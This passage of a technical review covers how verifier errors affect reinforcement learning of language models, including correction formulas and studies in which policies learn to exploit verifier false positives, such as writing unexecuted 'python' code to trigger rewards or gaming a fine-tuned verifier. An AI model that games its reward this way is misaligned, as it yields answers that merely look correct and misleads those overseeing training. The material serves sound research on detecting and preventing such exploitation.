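If errors only slow learning, more computation should compensate for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, varying both error rates from 0 to 0.5 and sampling 8, 16 or 32 answers per prompt. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model.

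More answers per prompt improved accuracy at every level of error but didn't eliminate the gap. An equation that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the larger model's results predicts that going from 8 to 32 answers raises accuracy by about 7 points, while reversing 40% of the rewards lowers it by about 18.

The equation can't show whether the gap narrows with more computation, because it assumes that extra answers help equally at every error rate. In an additional test with up to 64 answers per prompt, the larger model was more accurate with 64 answers and 30% of rewards reversed than with 4 answers and no errors. Sixteen times as many answers can therefore more than make up for a fairly high error rate, although the error-free run in this comparison used little computation and was not the best one.

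The study also doesn't directly test Rad and colleagues' prediction, which concerns longer training without a KL penalty. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a small penalty and made only one pass through the data, because the training reward had levelled off well before the end. Sampling more answers makes each update less erratic but doesn't restore the part of the average signal that random errors remove.

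### False positives and false negatives

Two verifiers with the same J can train a policy at different speeds because σ(p) depends on which kind of error they make. The table uses the formula for relative speed to compare two verifiers with J = 0.3, one that makes only false positives (ρ+ = 0.7) and one that makes only false negatives (ρ− = 0.7).

| Share of wrong answers | Speed with false positives only | Speed with false negatives only |
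|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 10% | 53% | 20% |

False positives do more harm on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to a hard problem and 100 are correct. One verifier rewards all 100 correct answers but also 630 wrong ones. A second verifier rewards only 30 answers, all correct. On easy problems, false negatives do more harm, because most of the answers the second verifier rejects are correct, while the first still rejects only wrong ones.

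This explains why false positives did more harm in Rad and colleagues' experiment, where about 87% of the model's initial answers were wrong. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% with only false positives and 16.0% with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link the difference to the late rates of 1/t² and 1/t, but the early part of training explains it better, because the late rates favour the verifier with only false positives, which did worse.

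The difference is smaller in real training than in the table because groups are small. When 90% of answers are wrong, the verifier with only false negatives gives no reward in 78% of groups of eight answers, so the policy learns nothing from them. Accounting for these groups reduces its speed advantage from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.3.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that false negatives do more harm, but their fitted equations support this only weakly. For the larger model, the equation predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would *raise* accuracy by about 8 points, with false positives raising it by less than one point more than false negatives. They warn against relying on such details because they ran each combination only once. For the smaller model, the equation predicts a loss of 6 points from false positives and 2 from false negatives. These differences are at least in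 the expected direction, because the smaller model gets more answers wrong.

El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with real reward models on GSM8K also suggest that false negatives can impair learning on easier problems. One reward model had ρ+ = 0.02 and ρ− = 0.39 (J = 0.59), and another had ρ+ = 0.22 and ρ− = 0.32 (J = 0.46). Without correction for these errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% accuracy with the first and 64.0% with the second, despite the first's higher J. However, a real reward model's errors are unlikely to be purely random, so the balance between false positives and false negatives may not be the only cause of the difference.

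## Can a noisy reward be corrected?

A simple formula can make a noisy reward correct on average, as long as the errors are random and their rates are known. It can't identify which individual rewards are wrong, and it makes the rewards more variable. In experiments, language models trained on corrected rewards have usually been a few percentage points more accurate. But for language models the formula does little more than rescale the reward, and some of the gains may be due to chance.

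### The unbiased estimator

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to adjust a classifier's loss so that on average it equals the loss on the true labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) applies the idea to rewards, replacing each observed reward with a surrogate chosen so that correct outputs average 1 and incorrect outputs average 0.

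Let a be the surrogate for an observed 1 and b the surrogate for an observed 0. The two requirements are

(1 − ρ−)a + ρ−b = 1

ρ+a + (1 − ρ+)b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives J(a − b) = 1, so a and b differ by 1/J. The second equation then gives b = −ρ+/J, and so a = (1 − ρ+)/J. One formula covers both cases:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ+) / J

With ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1, J is 0.7. An observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. The averages come out as required:

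correct output: 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1

incorrect output: 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0

Every individual corrected reward is wrong, because it is either 1.14 or −0.29 while the true reward is 1 or 0. The errors cancel only when averaged over many outputs.

### Rewards with more than two values

If the reward has several possible values, the error rates form a larger confusion matrix C. Each row gives the probabilities of the observed rewards for one true reward. If R lists the true values and R̂ their surrogates, the requirement is C × R̂ = R, so

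R̂ = C⁻¹ × R

Suppose a game's rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and each has an 80% chance of being observed correctly and a 10% chance of being observed as each of the other two. The surrogate rewards that replace them are −1.43, 0 and 1.43. When the true reward is 1, the surrogates average 0.8 × 1.43 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1.43) = 1.

For continuous rewards, Wang, Liu and Li divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as one value. Narrower intervals represent the reward more precisely but involve more error rates. The method fails if the matrix C has no inverse, as when two true rewards produce the same mix of observed rewards. With two values, the determinant of C is J, so the method fails when J = 0.

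### The cost in variance

Dividing by J magnifies the random variation in the rewards. The table shows this for a policy that is right half the time and a verifier with equal error rates.

| ρ+ and ρ− | J | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Variance of corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.56 |
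| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 25.00 |

The variance grows as 1/J². Wang, Liu and Li prove that the number of samples needed by a simple form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also grows no faster than 1/J². At J = 0.1, the algorithm could need 100 times as many samples as with true rewards.

However, the correction doesn't make the rewards less informative. It raises the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect outputs from J to 1, and the standard deviation grows by the same factor of 1/J, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. To limit the variance, Wang, Liu and Li suggest mixing the corrected reward with the uncorrected one, which brings back some of the bias.

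### Results in control tasks and games

Wang, Liu and Li tested surrogate rewards on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Every step has a true reward of 1 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the maximum score is 200. The errors turned some rewards into −1. The table gives average scores for Q-learning and DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

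| Algorithm | Noise level | Observed rewards | Surrogates, known error rates | Surrogates, estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| Q-learning | 0.3 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| Q-learning | 0.7 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| DDQN | 0.1 | 187.8 | 181.4 | 185.6 |
| DDQN | 0.3 | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| DDQN | 0.7 | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

The correction made little difference at the lowest noise level but rescued training at the highest, probably because the errors can reverse the goal. A CartPole policy controls how many rewards it collects, so if more than half of them turn into −1, the average reward per step is negative and the policy does best by dropping the pole at once. This can't happen to a language model that gets exactly one reward per answer, because shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change which answers are better.

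The results on Atari video games were less consistent. Wang, Liu and Li report that surrogates with estimated error rates improved the average score on five games by 80.8% at a noise level of 0.3. That figure compares the sums of the five scores, and Carnival alone accounts for 70% of the increase. The score on Phoenix barely changed, and the one on Seaquest fell by about a third.

### Estimating the error rates

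The error rates are rarely known in advance. Wang, Liu and Li estimate them from repeated observations. If an action in a given situation always has the same true reward, the most common observed reward is probably the true one, and the share of other values gives an estimate of the error rates. This resembles the first round of the Dawid–Skene method. In Atari games the same screen rarely appears twice, so the researchers treat neighbouring frames as the same situation.

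Repeating a check doesn't help when the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3.

A labelled calibration set avoids this problem. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, or about 1,494, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. They counted how often a reward model accepted the 747 wrong answers and rejected the 747 correct ones. Their theory gives a worst-case guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the resulting estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value. The ordinary standard error is only about 0.02.

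A bigger concern is whether the calibration answers resemble the policy's own. A changed number may be easier to spot than a mistake in reasoning, in which case the estimated false-positive rate is too low. Rad and colleagues advise measuring J early, because more computation won't help if J is zero or negative. But the policy's answers change during training, so an early measurement can go out of date.

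Rechecking some of the verdicts during training keeps the estimate up to date. Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10% of them.

For example, suppose a checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. A recheck of 60 rejected answers shows that 6 were correct, which suggests that about 60 of the 600 were. If all the accepted answers are correct, there are about 460 correct answers and ρ− is about 60/460, or 13%. But rechecking rejected answers can't reveal false positives. If 40 of the accepted answers were wrong, ρ− would be about 60/420, or 14%.

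A wrong estimate usually does limited harm when each answer gets one reward. The average corrected reward is then

a constant + (J / estimated J) × true reward

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so an error in the estimate of J only changes the size of the update. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result. If the estimate is 20% too high, the update is 17% too small. Getting the sign of J wrong is more serious, because the policy then learns to answer incorrectly. This is most likely when J is close to zero.

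### The distributional reward critic

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, correct rewards without estimating the error rates separately. They divide the reward range into intervals and train a neural network, the reward critic, to predict how likely the observed reward is to fall in each one, given the situation, the action and what happens next. The method treats the most likely interval as the one containing the true reward and shifts the observed reward into it. The policy trains on the shifted rewards while the critic keeps learning.

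The critic can handle continuous rewards and situations that never recur, because it learns from similar ones. Unlike the matrix formula, it can also reduce the variance. But it works only if the interval containing the true reward remains the most likely one. The critic would therefore learn a systematic error as if it were part of the true reward.

The basic version needs the reward range and the number of intervals as inputs. A more general version estimates both. To choose the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers and compares their losses, which rise with the number of intervals and level off near the right one. It estimates the range from only the last 20 rounds of training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, keeping all the old rewards lowered the score from 2,698 to 1,668, because the many low rewards from early training hid the policy's improvement.

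Chen and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated robots in 48 settings, with 50 runs in each. Both versions of the critic came within 5% of the best score in 44 settings, compared with 11 or 12 for the best competing method. The errors in these tests moved rewards between equal intervals, which suits the critic. With other kinds of error, the general version was at or near the top in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 7 for a competing method designed for such errors.

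The matrix correction did worse than no correction on two of the robots, even though it had the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest one reason is that it uses only the observed reward, not the situation. Another is that its performance depends on a scaling factor, which they left at 1 for these robots.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any constant added to the rewards and any positive factor that multiplies them. The simple correction consists of nothing else. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers out of four:

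| | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Corrected | 1.14, 1.14, −0.29, −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this in two ways. The first is to use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor 1/J survives. The second is to keep GRPO but divide by an estimate of the *true* rewards' standard deviation. They estimate the true variance as

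Z = variance of corrected rewards − [mρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − m)ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J²

where m is the group's mean corrected reward. The subtracted term is the variance that the errors add. With ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1 and a large group in which half the answers are correct, Z is 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, the variance of the true rewards. Dividing by its square root gives correct answers an average advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1, as with a perfect verifier.

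This estimate is unreliable in small groups, and El Mansouri and colleagues used groups of five. If ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.4 and the verifier accepts four answers out of five, Z is −0.67, which is impossible for a variance. The algorithm replaces such values with a small positive number, but if that number is very small, dividing by its square root would make the advantages huge.

### Backward and forward correction

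Cai and colleagues adapted two corrections to GRPO. The backward correction uses the unbiased estimator. The forward correction instead weights each answer's gradient and needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO normalises the rewards within each group, so the normalisation can't cancel them.

In a plain policy gradient, a forward correction can give accepted answers the weight ρ− and rejected ones the weight −(1 − ρ−). With ρ− = 0.1 and ρ+ = 0.2, the average weights are

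correct answer: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

incorrect answer: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.7

Under the forward weights, incorrect answers have an average weight of −J whatever the false-positive rate is, so the average update points in the right direction as long as J is positive. But these weights are the observed reward minus a fixed baseline of 1 − ρ−, and subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update. The average update therefore points in the right direction even without the correction, and the forward weights can change only how much the updates vary.

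In tests on mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues found that both corrections worked better than uncorrected training. The forward version learned faster and was more stable when errors were common. Rechecking rejections to estimate ρ− also did better than other recent methods.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't estimate error rates, for verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't. A language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems was nearly always right when it rejected one, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. With ρ+ = 0.9 and ρ− = 0, the unbiased estimator would turn an acceptance into 1 and a rejection into −9, so a few rejections would dominate training. Public tests for code caught 82% to 91% of faulty programs.

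### Gains with injected errors

El Mansouri and colleagues first tested their correction with random errors at known rates. The table shows final accuracy in percent with corrected Dr. GRPO, with the gain over uncorrected training in brackets.

| Model | Test | No errors | ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.2 | ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.2 (+1.8) | 68.3 (+6.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 71.0 (+11.2) | 54.7 (+4.5) |
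| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 43.3 (+3.6) | 39.1 (+4.9) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.7 (+0.7) | 53.0 (+0.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 45.2 (+5.7) | 31.6 (+6.7) |

The correction helped in every case but often recovered only part of the lost performance. At the higher error rates, Qwen3-4B was still 20.7 points below its error-free result, even though the corrected update equals the error-free one on average. The extra variance may explain some of this gap.

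At the lower error rates, Llama-3.2-1B was more accurate with corrected rewards than with error-free ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, helping the model generalise. The difference could also be due to chance, since they used a single random seed.

### Gains with real reward models

The gains were mostly smaller with real reward models, whose error rates El Mansouri and colleagues had to estimate. They converted each model's score to 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise.

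| Model and algorithm | Test | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6 | 74.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0 | 68.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B | 52.5 | 59.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 79.1 | 2.7 |
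| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B | 72.4 | 75.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.6 | 8.7 | 0.1 |

The reward model for code had ρ+ = 0.53 and ρ− = 0.23, so J was only 0.24. The smallest gain was about 5 of 3,765 test problems.

El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the simple correction. GRPO's normalisation should cancel this correction, so the results should match uncorrected GRPO, yet accuracy was 3.65 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but by their own argument it is more likely to be variation between runs. Only two of the eight gains in the table are larger than this drop, though all eight are positive, which would be unlikely if the correction had no effect.

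Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which corrections based on average error rates can't fix. For example, a checker that tolerates a relative error of 0.01% accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 but rejects 11 when the answer is 10. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed when the labels followed the model's own mistakes. They also report that neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections has been tested on false positives that a model can exploit.

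### Is correction just a higher learning rate?

In Dr. GRPO, every corrected advantage is the observed advantage divided by J. When J = 0.5, the correction doubles the reward's part of the update. Doubling the step size and halving the KL penalty would have the same effect, without changing any rewards.

Other results also suggest that correction often adds little. In Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors mostly slow training when J is positive, so training longer would work as well as correcting them. Lv and colleagues reversed 40% of rewards, made no correction, and got within four points of the accuracy reached with error-free rewards.

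However, rescaling doesn't fully explain El Mansouri and colleagues' gains. Their optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying all gradients by a constant has almost no effect on the step. The main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty. At J = 0.7, the correction is equivalent to lowering β from 0.01 to 0.007, but by their own equation, such a small penalty hardly affects the final accuracy, so weakening it can't account for a gain of 11 points.

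A direct test would compare corrected and uncorrected training at a matching step size and penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues don't report one, but they varied the clipping that limits each update. With standard clipping, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 4.0 to 7.7 points. With very tight clipping, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 1.2. This difference would make sense if the correction works by allowing larger changes to the policy.

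When J varies, correction can do more than rescale. If one verifier has J = 0.9 and another has J = 0.45, uncorrected Dr. GRPO learns twice as strongly from the first. Dividing by each verifier's own J removes the imbalance. El Mansouri and colleagues didn't test this, because they applied one pair of error rates to all prompts.

The variance adjustment in GRPO also affects some prompts more than others. With ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1, it should make updates about 1.4 times as large when half the answers to a prompt are wrong, and about 4.4 times as large when 1% are. That would undo the slowdown that false negatives cause late in training, but a group of five answers is far too small to show that only 1% are wrong.

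## What happens when the learner can exploit the reward's errors?

When a policy can learn to trigger a verifier's false positives, its accuracy can stall far below what it would otherwise reach, or it can lose skills it already had. This can happen even if the verifier makes few errors at the start. False negatives usually do less harm because the policy can often learn to avoid them. But not all false positives in real verifiers are exploitable. In a study of incomplete code tests, wrong programs earned rewards throughout training with little effect on accuracy.

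### Why J stops predicting the outcome

J can change during training as a policy learns to trigger or avoid systematic errors, and it doesn't show which answers benefit from those errors. The earlier verifier, whose only flaw is that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, has a false-negative rate of 0. Its J is therefore 1 − ρ+, which can't fall below 0 whatever the policy does, so the theory of random errors would rule out collapse. But if the word tends to appear in answers that use a poor method, rewarding the word also rewards the method, and true accuracy can fall almost to zero.

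### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues showed this by adding errors to a perfect verifier. Their problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so they could track true accuracy while training on a faulty reward. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates, with 64 problems per update and four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that the models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier.

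They distinguish four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes almost no errors at any point in training.
- **Delayed:** accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up close to it.
- **Plateau:** accuracy rises, then levels off well below the ideal run.
- **Collapse:** accuracy eventually falls, often to nearly zero.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Outcome |
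|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 16.2 | 20.6 | |
| None | 93.5 | 85.6 | Ideal |
| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 87.4 | 82.2 | Delayed |
| Reject half of correct answers at random | 80.0 | 84.1 | Delayed |
| Reject correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 93.0 | 85.2 | Delayed |
| Accept answers within 10% of the correct one | 54.3 | 69.2 | Plateau |
| Accept answers containing "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 | Plateau |
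| Accept answers containing "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 | Collapse |

With a verifier that rejected half its correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped, so "delayed" is a generous description.

The plateaus occurred because, with a tolerance for near misses, almost every answer earned a reward after about 50 updates, which left the policy few differences in reward to learn from. Qwen may also have learned less arithmetic than its plateaus suggest, since making its choice of words less random raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3% before any training.

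Wrong rejections did much less damage, even when they were almost universal. In one test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so J was close to 0 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo found wording that the language detector misclassified. Both models improved after a longer delay. A policy can improve this way only if it can avoid the rejections. If a verifier rejects every answer on a whole subject, the policy can't learn anything from that subject's problems.

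### Conditional advantage

Including either "Certainly" or "python" guaranteed a full reward, but "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to a collapse because of what the policy wrote with each word. It put "Certainly" at the start of a normal solution, which was mostly correct. With "python", it wrote Python-like code that was never run and then made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

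C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the GRPO advantage calculated from the perfect verifier's rewards. In the earlier group of four with one correct answer, it was +1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, the average true advantage of those two answers is +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong answers, the average is −0.58. A positive C(t) over many groups means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same problem.

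To see how well this predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one run for each. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | C(t) | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition step |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
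| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve problems without the phrase |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare, because they occurred in correct solutions, and they led to plateaus. Whether triggers with a negative conditional advantage spread depended on their initial frequency. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had about equally negative conditional advantages, but the first was twice as common and ruined the policy, while the second died out. A rare trigger of this kind probably earns too few early rewards to compete with correct solutions.

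J would not have revealed the danger. Because the triggers appeared in so few answers, all four verifiers started with a J of about 0.85 or more. Random false positives lowered OLMo's score by only 6 points, even though J was 0.5.

A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 50% of the time, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training was only slightly delayed. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 updates. One likely reason is that correct solutions eventually earned more reward than the trigger did.

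The outcome also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. But when the verifier accepted near misses, this model's accuracy collapsed at all but the smallest tolerance tested, while the base models' accuracy had only plateaued.

Developers could calculate the conditional advantage before training, but only if they already knew the trigger and could tell which answers were truly correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that the training record can't generally substitute for this knowledge.

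### A lower error rate with a worse result

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the policies, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than with the full range. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

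Suppose the correct answer is 100. A verifier that accepts anything from 90 to 110 rewards overestimates and underestimates equally. If it accepts only 100 to 110, a policy whose answers center on 100 loses the reward whenever it falls slightly short, while a policy whose answers center on 105 can vary by 5 in either direction and still get full reward. The one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but it teaches the policy to overshoot, which makes exact answers rarer.

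### Alternating with a perfect verifier

A perfect verifier may be impractical to use for every update, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one for only some of them. When they used it for every tenth update, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Training with the "python" verifier still collapsed, though a little more slowly. Using the perfect verifier for every second update prevented the collapse.

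In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger anyway. It learned to combine the trigger with a correct solution, which earned a reward from both verifiers. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so its updates had no effect, and all further learning came from the perfect verifier. Occasional reliable checks can therefore protect accuracy without stopping the policy from using the trigger.

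### How often real verifiers err

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct, after confirming that its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators. At least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each checker rejected. The first four datasets contain mathematics problems, and the last covers subjects such as physics and finance.

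| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8 | 14 | 11 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen-Math | 5 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| Hugging Face | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 53 |

In one case, a checker rejected 45° because the answer key had π/4. The checkers also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers.

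In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, whereas the false-negative rate ρ− is a share of correct answers. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker rejects 80 of those along with all 200 incorrect ones, ρ− is only 0.1, but 29% of the rejections are mistakes.

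Xu and colleagues also measured these errors during training on hard problems. About 20% of all answers were correct but rejected by the checker. At one point early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, but the policy had failed to solve only 35%. Under GRPO, the policy learned nothing from the other 15%, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

Code tests tend to err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, in which a known-incorrect fix passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Having language models write replacement tests isn't a reliable solution, because 61.9% of the replacements in the same audit were defective and rejected the reference solution.

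Policies have also learned to exploit language models that act as judges, in some cases until training collapsed.

### Incomplete code tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how incomplete tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and criteria before collecting the results. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python problems. Five runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per problem, and five used a newer set with about 105 per problem. Each run lasted 400 updates.

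The original tests gave a training reward 8.37 points higher. But on 292 new problems, scored with the larger sets of tests, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points less accurate. The upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen as the largest acceptable loss. That threshold was fairly generous, though, because training raised accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so even a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

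The loss was small even though many wrong programs earned rewards. A check before training had found weak tests for 77 of the 250 problems. On these, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed and judged about 48% to be truly wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as defective extra tests or time limits.

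These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time, but they had no common trigger. "Certainly" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, while a wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually doesn't help with the next. Even on the problem Zhang examined most closely, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one trick.

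GRPO also put little pressure on the policy to favor wrong programs, since a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one in its group. A group reinforces only wrong programs when every program accepted in it is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, so there was some pressure to exploit the errors.

Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and that training didn't teach it new ones. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded programs that were false positives rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, then ran new training for 800 updates with each. In neither model did the share of groups in which only wrong programs were rewarded grow.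 The evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model, because the Llama test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. All the models were small and the programs short, so the study can't rule out that a larger model would find a more general trick.

### What better verifiers add

Improving a verifier's accuracy usually raises the trained policy's accuracy by only one to three percentage points. A common approach is to keep the rule-based checker and have a small language model recheck the answers it rejects. Xu and colleagues trained a model called TinyV to do this. Huang and colleagues tried both an off-the-shelf model and a version they fine-tuned to recognise correct answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The two studies used different benchmarks, so results are comparable only within a row.

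| Second verifier | Policy | Rules only | With second verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 | 2.6 |
| TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| Off-the-shelf model | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 55.6 | 0.6 |

TinyV added 6% overhead to training, and the off-the-shelf model added 25.7% to the training time. Gupta and Joshi report an even smaller gain for xVerify, another trained verifier, which improved training by only 0.8 points even though it was far more accurate than a rule-based checker in offline tests.

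Much of TinyV's gain comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to verify. On the other three, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers scored those benchmarks with the same rule-based checker that wrongly rejects some correct answers.

The fine-tuned verifier shows why offline accuracy can mislead. Of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, the verifier recognised 62% after fine-tuning, up from 49%. But after about 450 updates, the policy learned to exploit it, and the observed reward rose sharply while true accuracy fell. The 55.6% in the table is the best result from that run. On a second dataset, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than rules alone (55.5% compared with 58.7%). The off-the-shelf model had weaknesses too, but the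 policy didn't exploit them, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough.

Some verifiers seem harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a version of xVerify that gives only a verdict, with no written reasoning. The observed reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout that run. A better verifier also helps more when the rules are very inaccurate. On the general science data, where the Hugging Face checker rejected about half of all correct answers, adding a second verifier raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

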